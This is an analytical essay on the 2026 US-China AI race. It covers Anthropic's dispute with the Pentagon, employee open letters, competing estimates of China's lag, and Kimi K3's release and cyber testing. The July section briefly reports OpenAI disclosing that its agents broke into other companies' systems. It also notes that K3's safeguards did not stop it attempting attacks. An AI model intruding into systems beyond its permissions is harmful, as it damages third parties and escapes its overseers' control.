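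On 26 February Dario Amodei refused, and in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) he gave a different reason for each limit. He considered mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, even where the law had not caught up with it. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current AI was too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a person involved. He had offered to help make it more reliable, and the Pentagon had not accepted.

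Amodei said officials had threatened both to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to remove its safeguards and to label the company a "supply chain risk". He said the government had never given an American firm that label. He called the threats contradictory, because the label implied that Anthropic was a danger while use of the Act would mean Claude was essential.

The government carried out the second threat. On 27 February Trump announced that federal agencies would stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the designation. The formal letter reached the company on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the designation applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, and said Anthropic would challenge it in court. He also offered to supply the models at nominal cost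 during the changeover, because the country was engaged in major combat operations, and wrote that Anthropic had "much more in common" with the Pentagon than differences.

Amodei had not become less worried about China. His February statement begins with the "existential importance" of using AI to defeat "our autocratic adversaries". In it, he says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and he supports strong chip controls, as he had after R1's release. If fear of China could make anyone accept whatever terms the government set, it would probably have made him accept them, but he refused, and Anthropic lost its government contracts.

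Amodei's fear of a world dominated by autocracies may even have contributed to the refusal, because a government that used AI to watch its whole population would create part of that danger at home. Someone who fears China mainly as a military rival would have less reason to refuse over surveillance. Commercial motives could also have contributed, since a public stand on principle might help a company recruit staff and win customers. But no one could be sure in February that it would make up for the lost federal business.

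### The staff letters

Employees of Anthropic's competitors Google and OpenAI sided with it in an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their companies' leaders to refuse the same two uses and accused the Pentagon of playing the companies off against each other. The first count comes from The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*, and a slightly later one from Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. The figures for 28 February come from a blog post, Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). The last count comes from Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026).

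| Date in 2026 | Google | OpenAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 27 February, first reports | 175 | nearly 50 | about 225 |
| About 27 February, later report | almost 400 | more than 50 | more than 450 |
| 28 February | 573 | 93 | 666 |
| 10 March | not given separately | not given separately | nearly 900 |

The organisers, who worked for neither company, checked that every signer was a current employee. About half of those who had signed by the second count kept their names off the public list. More than 100 Google AI employees wrote separately to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same limits.

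OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the collapse of Anthropic's talks. Altman had told staff that OpenAI would draw the same lines as Anthropic, and the company insisted that the contract respected them. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*, OpenAI claimed that its deal had more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified AI work. Nolan writes that OpenAI seemingly accepted what Anthropic had rejected. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the deal in early March, objecting that the company had announced it before properly defining the limits. She also wrote in her statement that "AI has an important role in national security" (Michigan Public, 2026).

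On 9 March Anthropic filed two lawsuits against the designation. Hours later, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, asked to file a brief supporting the company. They acted in a personal capacity (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Jeff Dean, Google Chief Scientist, and other AI researchers*, 2026). They argued that punishing a leading American AI company would hurt the country's "industrial and scientific competitiveness". They were using competition with other countries as an argument against the Pentagon, much as Cruz and Cantwell had used it on opposite sides of the debate over regulation. But the brief was written to persuade a judge, so it may not show what worried the signers most.

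### Conditions on service

One reading of these events is that fear of China did not lead researchers to serve the state unconditionally. This seems right for Amodei but is less clear for the signers, because the letter didn't record their views on China. A Google engineer who had never worried about China would have had no such fear to overcome before signing, so that signature would not show how strongly the fear motivates people who have it.

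On another reading, the signers were a minority who accepted most defence work. The 573 signers were less than one percent of the staff of Google's parent company, which employs well over 100,000 people, though their share of the AI researchers could be much larger. It is also hard to know why the others didn't sign. Some will have supported the Pentagon, and others will have agreed with the letter but feared for their jobs, as the number of anonymous signatures suggests.

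The idea that most signers accepted other military uses has better support. The letter objected to two uses and left out logistics, intelligence and cyber defence. AI researchers surveyed in 2019 objected far more to autonomous weapons than to logistics. The survey and the letter involved different people and were more than six years apart, one before DeepSeek's rise and one after, but both groups drew similar distinctions between military uses.

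Some employees wanted much more, calling on Google, Microsoft and Amazon to reject the Pentagon's advances and disclose their contracts with immigration agencies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*. Their distrust of their own government went beyond two uses of AI. In April more than 560 Google employees asked the company to refuse all classified work, according to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. Even that demand may follow from the original limits. Classified networks are cut off from the internet, and the signers argued that harmful uses could take place there without employees knowing. Someone who would accept intelligence work but not mass surveillance might refuse both if they could not tell them apart.

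The two readings are compatible, and together they suggest that a government could recruit more researchers by offering enforceable limits than by describing China as more frightening. None of the quoted objections depended on the size of the lag. The lag had widened in late 2025, so a researcher whose urgency tracked it might have felt freer to refuse, but nobody gave that as a reason.

Executives and politicians continued to describe China as a threat. At the Hill and Valley Forum in Washington on 24 March, two weeks after the court filing, China came up as a source of anxiety in nearly every session, according to Fortune (2026). Senator Rick Scott told the audience that China's government wanted to destroy the American way of life.

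### A researcher who accepted

Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, is the clearest known case of a frontier researcher taking a government post after DeepSeek. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose him to run CAISI. He lasted four days, according to Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman who wrote to Lutnick about the centre's leadership. The department said it had decided to "move in a different direction" (Mitchell, 2026). MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that officials removed Burns after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

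Burns's reasons for accepting are not public. They could have included China, but CAISI also tests American models for dangerous abilities, which attracts researchers who worry about AI itself. Before DeepSeek's rise, the same body had recruited Paul Christiano, a longtime AI safety researcher who had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce.

If the Post's report is right, the government turned away a willing expert because of a quarrel with his former employer. Anthropic is one of the few companies where people learn to build frontier models, so excluding its former staff would shrink a small pool of candidates. The administration was less strict about the company's products. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), by 29 April the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation and use Anthropic's newest models.

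## April to June 2026: measures that disagree

In the spring of 2026, estimates of how far China trailed the United States in AI varied widely. In mid-April the *AI Index Report 2026*, the annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2026), put the American lead at 2.7 percent. On 1 May CAISI (2026) published a test of DeepSeek's new model, V4 Pro, that placed it eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI, using data up to 28 May, found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months. All three results can be correct because they compare different models on different tasks.

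| Source | What it compares | Where the scores come from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | Best American and best Chinese model, March 2026 | Votes by users of the website Arena | 39 points, or 2.7% |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, April 2026 | Tasks solved, on public and private tests | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed model, January to May 2026 | A single scale built from many benchmarks | 4 months, or 8 points |

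### Stanford's 2.7 percent

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, turns its users' votes between pairs of answers into ratings like those of chess players. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest American rating, 1,503, and Dola-Seed 2.0 had the highest Chinese one, 1,464. On a scale of this kind, the share of votes that the higher-rated model should win is

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

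where *d* is the difference between the two ratings. With *d* = 39, *P* comes to 0.56. If users compared the two models 100 times, they would prefer the American one about 56 times.

The 2.7 percent is 39 divided by 1,464. Only differences between ratings affect the predicted votes, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary, as it is for temperatures in Celsius. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, Opus's lead would become 8.4 percent, and if it added 1,000, the lead would become 1.6 percent, though users would still prefer Opus 56 percent of the time in both cases. The percentage also depends on which rating one divides by. Stanford HAI gives the 49-point lead of closed over open-weight models as 3.3 percent in one place and 3.4 percent in another.

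The gap in Arena ratings narrowed until R1 and then widened slightly. In May 2023, according to Fortune (2026), the best American model rated above 1,300 and the best Chinese one below 1,000, a gap at which users would choose the American answer about 85 percent of the time or more. By February 2025, R1 trailed OpenAI's o1 by only 5 points. The American lead had grown to 39 points by the time Stanford announced that the gap had "effectively closed". That description is fair for the three years as a whole, because with a 39-point lead users would choose the American answer only about 56 percent of the time. But China had lost a little ground on this measure over the previous year, and a reader who took the announcement as news would have concluded that it had just gained some.

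Votes also hide differences that appear on hard tasks. Many of the questions people ask a chatbot are easy enough for either model, so votes on them depend on taste. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the better model wins 90 percent of votes on difficult questions and 50 percent on all others. If 15 percent of the questions are difficult, it wins 0.15 × 90 + 0.85 × 50 = 56 percent overall. A large advantage on difficult work can therefore produce the lead Stanford reported.

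Stanford HAI also describes doubts about Arena. According to one analysis it cites, companies can test several versions of a model before choosing which to list, and training on Arena data raises a model's score there without necessarily making it better at anything else. American and Chinese companies could both do these things, so it is unclear whether this would make the measured gap too large or too small.

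### DeepSeek's own account of V4

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, the day after OpenAI released GPT-5.5. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report, describes two open-weight models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. Multiplying active parameters by tokens gives about three times the training computation of V3.

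Most of the new engineering concerns long texts. Both models can handle a million tokens at once. At that length, V4-Pro uses 27 percent of the computation per token that its predecessor V3.2 used, and 10 percent of the memory for earlier text. It does this by compressing its record of the earlier text and, in some layers, using only selected parts of that record. DeepSeek also changed the last stage of training. It trained separate models to specialise in fields such as maths, coding and agent work, then trained a single model to imitate all of them.

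DeepSeek wrote that V4-Pro fell marginally short of GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on reasoning tests, which suggested that it trailed the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". It acknowledged larger gaps in factual knowledge, with V4-Pro scoring 57.9 percent on SimpleQA-Verified and Gemini 75.6 percent. V4-Pro did best in competitive programming, with a rating that would have placed it 23rd among human contestants on the Codeforces site. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* agreed that the model had not closed the gap, but said the distance "feels further" than DeepSeek's estimate.

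### How CAISI got eight months

CAISI borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. Here the students are AI models and the questions are benchmark tasks. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the probability that the model solves the task is

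*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)).

A model's probability of succeeding at a task is the logistic function of its ability minus the task's difficulty, so a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to five fields (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a field.

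The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds equal e^(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*), so when two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI scaled the abilities so that each additional 200 points triples the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, times V4's. On a task that V4 solves half the time, V4's odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 12.5 to 1, so GPT-5.5 should succeed 12.5/13.5 of the time, or about 93 percent. On a harder task that V4 solves 5 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 40 percent of the time.

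The gap on a whole benchmark is usually smaller than this, because benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. If V4 had odds of 10 to 1 of solving each task in half of a benchmark and 1 to 10 for each task in the other half, it would average 50 percent. With odds 12.5 times better on every task, GPT-5.5 would solve nearly all of the easy tasks and 56 percent of the hard ones, for an average of 77 percent rather than 93. CAISI's results on two of its private tests are similar, with V4 scoring 44 and 46 percent and GPT-5.5 scoring 78 and 79.

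To express the gap in ability in months, CAISI plotted the abilities of each country's best models against their release dates and fitted a straight line to each series. The American line is roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one. V4's estimated ability was also close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, eight and a half months before V4.

### Why V4 looked better in DeepSeek's tests

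CAISI noted that on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen, V4 looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. That comparison is CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's scores. DeepSeek's own estimate of the lag went up to six months, only two months less than CAISI's. Opus 4.6 appears in both sets of results, so it offers the clearest comparison. The figures are the percentage of tasks each model solved.

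| Tester | Benchmark | What it tests | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90.1 | 91.3 | – |
| DeepSeek | SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 80.6 | 80.8 | – |
| DeepSeek | LiveCodeBench | Programming | 93.5 | 88.8 | – |
| DeepSeek | Terminal Bench 2.0 | Agent work on a command line | 67.9 | 65.4 | – |
| CAISI | GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90 | 91 | 96 |
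| CAISI | SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| CAISI | FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| CAISI | OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition maths | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| CAISI | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| CAISI | PortBench (private) | Translating programs between languages | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| CAISI | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 32 | 46 | 71 |

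The two testers agree almost exactly on GPQA Diamond, which CAISI repeated to make sure it was running V4 properly. V4 falls well behind on the last three rows, none of which DeepSeek had reported. CAISI built PortBench itself and has not published it, and only a few outside parties may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 tasks. A company can't train for a test it has never seen, so CAISI explains the gap by saying that DeepSeek's public scores overstate the model's ability. Epoch AI similarly reports evidence that open-weight models in general do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on the public ones.

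That explanation doesn't cover everything. DeepSeek also left FrontierScience and OTIS-AIME out of its report, and V4 beat Opus 4.6 on both, so a benchmark's absence doesn't by itself mean that V4 did badly on it. V4 may simply be weaker at cybersecurity and abstract puzzles than at science and maths, whether or not anyone has published the questions. If DeepSeek trained for the public tests, V4 should disappoint on new problems of every kind. If V4's abilities are uneven, the eight months don't matter to a user who needs a maths assistant.

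V4's uneven performance also affects the estimate, because the formula gives each model a single ability score. Of the nine benchmarks CAISI ran on V4, three covered maths, one covered cybersecurity and one covered abstract reasoning. Because the fields are weighted equally, the cybersecurity and abstract reasoning tests, where V4 was weak, each count for much more than any maths test. That weighting would suit someone concerned about cyberattacks but not someone buying a model for a school. CAISI also ran only a sample of the cybersecurity tasks and used the fitted formula to estimate the results for the rest.

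The Decoder objected more fundamentally that CAISI likely has its own political agenda. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, and the commerce secretary had used its previous DeepSeek evaluation to proclaim American dominance. Outsiders also can't rerun a private test. However, CAISI committed to the full set of benchmarks before seeing the results, and it published a finding favourable to DeepSeek. On five of seven benchmarks, V4 cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in price and ability. In the September 2025 evaluation, the price comparison had favoured the American model.

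The Decoder also noted that CAISI's chart shows the American lead widening, whereas an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis shows it staying the same. The two may not conflict. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of that index, and that its scores can't exceed 100. As models approach the top of a bounded scale, the same difference in ability produces a smaller difference in points, so the gap in ability can grow while the gap in points stays the same.

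The best check on CAISI's estimate comes from Epoch AI, which is outside the government. On its capability index, V4 Pro scored 149.2 and GPT-5 scored 150.0, a difference well inside the margin of error. Epoch AI thus also puts V4 about level with an American model from August 2025. But it rates V4 slightly below two other Chinese models released in April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (151.0) and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 (150.9). Although the scores are too close to rank the three with confidence, China's lag may be somewhat shorter than the eight months that may be right for V4.

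### Three ways to turn scores into months

New models arrive every few weeks or months and rarely score exactly the same as an older one. An analyst who wants a lag in months therefore has to decide which date to count from, and scaling01 describes three options:

- **Next model above:** count from the release of the frontier model that scored just above the trailing one. This gives too short a lag, because the trailing model hasn't quite reached that level.
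- **Next model below:** count from the frontier model that scored just below. This gives too long a lag, because the trailing model has already passed it.
- **Trend line:** fit a line through the frontier models and count from the date when the line reached the trailing model's score.

The choice of method makes a considerable difference. Epoch AI has published both the frontier models' scores and a fitted trend, so we can apply all three methods to Chinese models from that spring.

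| Chinese model | Score | Next model above | Next model below | Trend line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, 20 April | 151.0 | 5.1 months (Gemini 3 Pro) | 6.4 months (GPT-5 Pro) | 7.7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 24 April | 149.2 | 8.5 months (GPT-5) | 10.5 months (o3-pro) | 9.2 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max, 19 May | 153.6 | 5.3 months (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 6.0 months (Gemini 3 Pro) | 6.5 months |

On a single scale, three Chinese models released within a month of one another give lags from five months to more than ten. The trend-line estimate falls between those of the other two methods only for V4, though one would expect it to do so for all three models. American progress was below its long-run trend between August and November 2025, so the line reached the scores of Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Max before any real model did. scaling01 prefers the trend line because a single early or late release affects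 it less, but it also hides real breaks in the pace of progress, which matter most to someone watching for a shock.

All of these are backward-looking lags, meaning the time since the frontier stood where China stands now. scaling01 distinguishes them from the forward-looking lag, the time China will need to reach today's frontier. The two are equal only if both countries advance at the same speed. If China is 8 points behind and the American frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, the backward-looking lag is about seven months. But if China gains only 10 points a year, it will need almost ten months to gain those 8 points. Someone deciding whether to leave a company for a government job would presumably care more about the forward-looking lag, but nearly every published figure is backward-looking because the forward-looking lag requires a forecast.

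In April, Anthropic gave a limited group access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. scaling01 estimated its score at about 161 on Epoch AI's scale, far above that of any Chinese model. Counting it would lengthen the forward-looking lag but leave the backward-looking one unchanged, since no Chinese model was near that level.

### Epoch AI's four months

Epoch AI's spring figure compares open-weight models with closed ones rather than China with the United States. The two comparisons overlap heavily because most leading open-weight models are Chinese, but the figure doesn't reflect China's closed models. Qwen3.7-Max, the strongest Chinese model that May, comes from a series that Alibaba has kept closed.

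Epoch AI also reported an average gap of 8 points. In a separate analysis, it estimated that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress, nearly twice the four months in the headline. Epoch AI compares the 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

The discrepancy comes from how Epoch AI defines catching up. It recalculated every model's score many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an older frontier model if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the resamples. The older model therefore counts as still ahead only if it is clearly better. If Epoch AI required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag would be six months, close to the seven that the trend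 implies.

Under the 5 percent rule, poorer data make the lag look shorter, because a model with a less certain score will more often come out ahead by luck. Epoch AI warns that the four-month estimate may be too low, because open-weight models do worse on private tests and closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best models.

Epoch AI and CAISI therefore disagree much less than they appear to. When both count from a model's central score, estimates of the gap range from about five months to more than ten, depending on the model and the method. CAISI's eight months falls well within that range, as does the seven-month average Epoch AI had found for China since 2023. None of the spring's figures shows a sudden change in China's position, though someone who saw only the headlines might have thought there had been one in either direction.

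### Two polls of Americans

The United States led on all of these measures, but 12 percent of Americans thought it was more advanced than China in developing AI, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Thirty-six percent chose China, 18 percent considered the two about equal, and 33 percent were not sure. Pew surveyed 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June.

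A poll published the same month by the London consultancy Public First had a different result. It covered more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China. According to *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen, 2026), respondents in 11 of the countries put China ahead, including at least 40 percent of those in Canada, Britain and France. The exceptions were Japan, India, Vietnam and the United States. Among American respondents, 51 percent put the United States ahead, 24 percent chose China and 25 percent answered "don't know", according to Futurism.

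These three answers add up to 100 percent, so Public First apparently offered no way to call the countries equal. That can explain only part of the difference from Pew. If everyone who told Pew the countries were equal had chosen the United States, along with enough unsure respondents to reduce the unsure share to 25 percent, the share choosing the United States would have been 12 + 18 + 8 = 38 percent. That is 13 points short of Public First's figure. To reach 51 percent, about one American in eight would also have had to switch from China to the United States. The wording may explain the remaining gap, since Public First asked about "capability and innovation" and Pew about being "more advanced", or the two samples may have differed. Either way, Americans probably don't hold firm opinions on this question, since two polls in one month produced such different results.

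Pew also asked how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI, and 43 percent said it was extremely or very important.

| Group | China is more advanced | Very or extremely important that the US leads |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans and those leaning Republican | 30% | 54% |
| Democrats and those leaning Democratic | 43% | 34% |
| Men | 31% | 50% |
| Women | 41% | 36% |

The groups that put China ahead care least about leading, which is the opposite of what we might expect if believing that a rival is ahead made people more anxious to win. The pattern doesn't support the idea that alarm about China's position makes people want to beat it, but doesn't refute it either. Republicans and Democrats differ in many other ways, and the table doesn't show whether people who think China is ahead care more or less about leading than others in their own party. Also, people who badly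 want their country to lead may be reluctant to believe that it doesn't.

### Where beliefs about the lag come from

The press is one likely source of the belief that China is winning. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* suggests that people had absorbed the headlines about cheap and capable Chinese models. Stanford's figure suited such headlines, and Fortune introduced it by writing that China had taken a bite out of America's lead. A reader who remembers "nearly closed" from one article and "eight months behind" from another cannot easily reconcile them. "China is catching up" is also more memorable than "China is still about seven months behind", which would have been accurate at almost any time since 2023.

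Some respondents may have been thinking of something other than language models. Fortune reported from the same Stanford study that China leads the world in AI patents, publications and robot installations. A person who thinks of factory robots when asked about AI could correctly put China first, and none of the measures of the lag would be relevant to that belief.

Party loyalty seems to matter as well. Republicans were almost twice as likely as Democrats to put the United States ahead, 17 percent against 9. On 10 June, President Trump said "We are leading China by a lot" (quoted in Dahlkamp, 2026, *People around the world see a winner on AI*). People who trust him have a reason to believe this that doesn't depend on benchmarks. But even loyal Republicans were getting a mixed message, because at about the same time David Sacks, until recently Trump's adviser on AI, was warning that America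 could lose the race if it made companies get new models approved like medicines.

People who use chatbots answered only modestly differently from those who don't. In both groups, 36 percent told Pew Research Center that China was ahead. Users were less often unsure, and more of them chose the United States (16 percent, compared with 9 percent of non-users). But someone who uses only ChatGPT learns little about how it compares with DeepSeek.

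Researchers can judge the gap better than the public because they can read CAISI's appendix, and many have tried the Chinese models on their own problems. But no comparable poll has asked them which country is ahead or by how many months. Their answers that spring would have depended on which tests they looked at. In the tests closest to their own work, a cybersecurity specialist would have seen a wide American lead and a mathematician hardly any.

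The disagreement between measures makes it harder to test whether urgency follows the lag, because researchers can respond only to the lag they believe in. Under the invented tracking formula *U* = 80 − 3*g*, where *U* is urgency and *g* is the lag in months, a researcher who accepts Epoch AI's four months has an urgency of 68, and one who accepts CAISI's eight months has an urgency of 56. Each researcher's urgency follows the evidence they accept, but if a survey assigned both the same published lag, the difference would look like noise. Someone who read about Stanford's report in April and CAISI's in May might also have become less worried without any change in China's position. Anyone surveying researchers would therefore need to ask each of them how far behind they think China is before asking how much China's progress worries them.

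## July to December 2026: a second shock, its correction and a competing fear

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and for the second time in eighteen months Americans announced that China had caught up. This was a better opportunity than January 2025 to test whether researchers' urgency follows estimates of China's position. CAISI had estimated an eight-month gap only eleven weeks earlier, so people had a definite figure to revise, and within a week of the release government testers published results suggesting China had not caught up. But on 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems, so anyone who grew more worried that month could have been worried about China, the models, or both.

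### What Moonshot released

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), while DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. Moonshot, which had roughly 300 employees according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, promised to publish K3's weights by 27 July.

Moonshot reported K3's scores on 35 benchmarks. scaling01 counted K3 ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) quotes Moonshot's claim that K3 "substantially outperformed" both Opus 4.8 and Sol. The claim is fair for Opus but overstates K3's lead over Sol, which K3 beat on just over half of the tests Moonshot had chosen.

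Outside rankings were slightly less favorable. Artificial Analysis ranked K3 behind Fable 5 and Sol but ahead of Opus 4.8, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. On Arena, however, K3 beat Fable 5 and Sol at front-end coding (building the visible part of a website).

R1 had sold for about a twenty-seventh of OpenAI's price, but K3's discount was much smaller. Moonshot charged $15 per million tokens, a little under a third of the $50 for Fable 5 and 17 times the price of DeepSeek V4. Artificial Analysis measured the average cost of completing a task at $0.95 for K3, $1.06 for Sol and $2.75 for Fable 5. K3 was only about 10 percent cheaper than Sol by that measure, so the surprise this time was mostly about its ability.

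### "A matter of weeks"

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said the US had lost its "commanding lead". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". As quoted by the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, the report put the gap at "something approaching a matter of weeks", down from the conventional estimate of six to eight months.

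Whether that is right depends on where one starts counting. Fable 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as Anthropic's flagship in June. If K3 was better than Opus 4.8 and worse than Fable 5, it had reached a level that Anthropic passed only weeks before. But Anthropic had unveiled Mythos Preview, which it kept from the public, on 7 April. Counting from then gives more than three months, assuming K3 hadn't matched that model either. The newsletter Interconnects thought the gap had shrunk from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. Fedasiuk himself sounded less certain a few days later. "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on," he said in an interview for Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*

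The release embarrassed some specialists. A week earlier, the research firm SemiAnalysis had called Chinese laboratories "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind pointed out the line after K3 appeared. Gordon reports that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable 5 until early 2027. K3 fell short of Fable 5 on most tests, so that forecast had not yet been proved wrong, but it no longer looked cautious.

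Americans also disagreed about how Moonshot had achieved K3's performance. Anthropic had accused the company of distilling Claude models on an industrial scale. In a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a contributor named McGuire noted that K3 often identified itself as Claude. This is some evidence of distillation, but a model can also pick up the name from web pages containing Claude's answers, much as DeepSeek's V3 had picked up text by OpenAI's models. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called K3 "a very good model" and thought distillation could not explain its performance. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution agreed. The dispute matters for the forward-looking lag because a company that depends on distillation will slow down if its rivals cut off access to their models.

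Investors again sold technology shares. According to Memorandum's *China Keeps Reaching The Frontier*, within a day Apple briefly overtook Nvidia as the world's most valuable company, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC fell 7 percent and the technology investor SoftBank fell 9 percent. TSMC had just reported a 77 percent rise in quarterly operating profit. The newsletter attributes all three movements to K3, which is plausible but hard to check, since shares can also fall on good results when investors had hoped for better. As in 2025, a sale of chip shares is better evidence of changes in expected profits than of fear of China.

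In Washington, people used K3 to support policies they already wanted. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, took it as proof that America should not regulate its laboratories, and Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) notes that he had argued this for years. Gordon thought the model might lead the government to loosen its restrictions on American models, or might encourage those who wanted to cripple China's AI industry.

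### The correction

On 23 July CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, published test results for K3's ability to hack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) judged it "significantly below" that of the best models.

One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measures how far it gets in turning each into a working attack. K3 scored 32 percent. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had been the best open-weight model at hacking until then and scored 24 percent. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running the attacker's own code on the target, while the strongest models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

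The institutes also tested K3 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, whereas the two most reliable models had completed it in six and seven out of ten. Even one success is a reason for concern, because anyone can download K3 and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

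The results do not contradict Arena or Artificial Analysis, which measured other things. But they do bear on Dario Amodei's estimate in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, which K3 had seemed to overturn. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) set that estimate beside Moonshot's release of a rival to American models ten weeks later. K3 trailed badly in hacking, so its release was poor evidence against Amodei's estimate. However, the assessment did not give the gap in months, and the institutes could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

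A second correction came from Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, who said Chinese AI trailed American AI by six to eighteen months, mainly because it lacked computing power, not talent (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). Liang competes with Moonshot, so he had little reason to praise K3, and a company short of chips benefits when others believe that chips are what it lacks. But he knows better than any American commentator what a Chinese laboratory can do, and even his lowest estimate of the gap, six months, is longer than Interconnects' highest.

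Neither correction ended the alarm. On the day the joint assessment came out, DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) described China as trailing by just a few months and reported new threats from the Trump administration. In mid-September, Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) still described China as closing the gap. It quoted Samm Sacks, by then at Johns Hopkins University, who called the gap "narrow and fragile".

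### The estimates turn again

By late autumn the forecasts pointed the other way. DeepSeek's September release, a version of V4.1-Flash, belonged to its smaller line of models and was not comparable to R1. On 19 November an American rule took effect that closed a large gap in the export controls. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad instead of importing them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expected to need a year or more between major releases, twice as long as before, if it lost all access to chips abroad.

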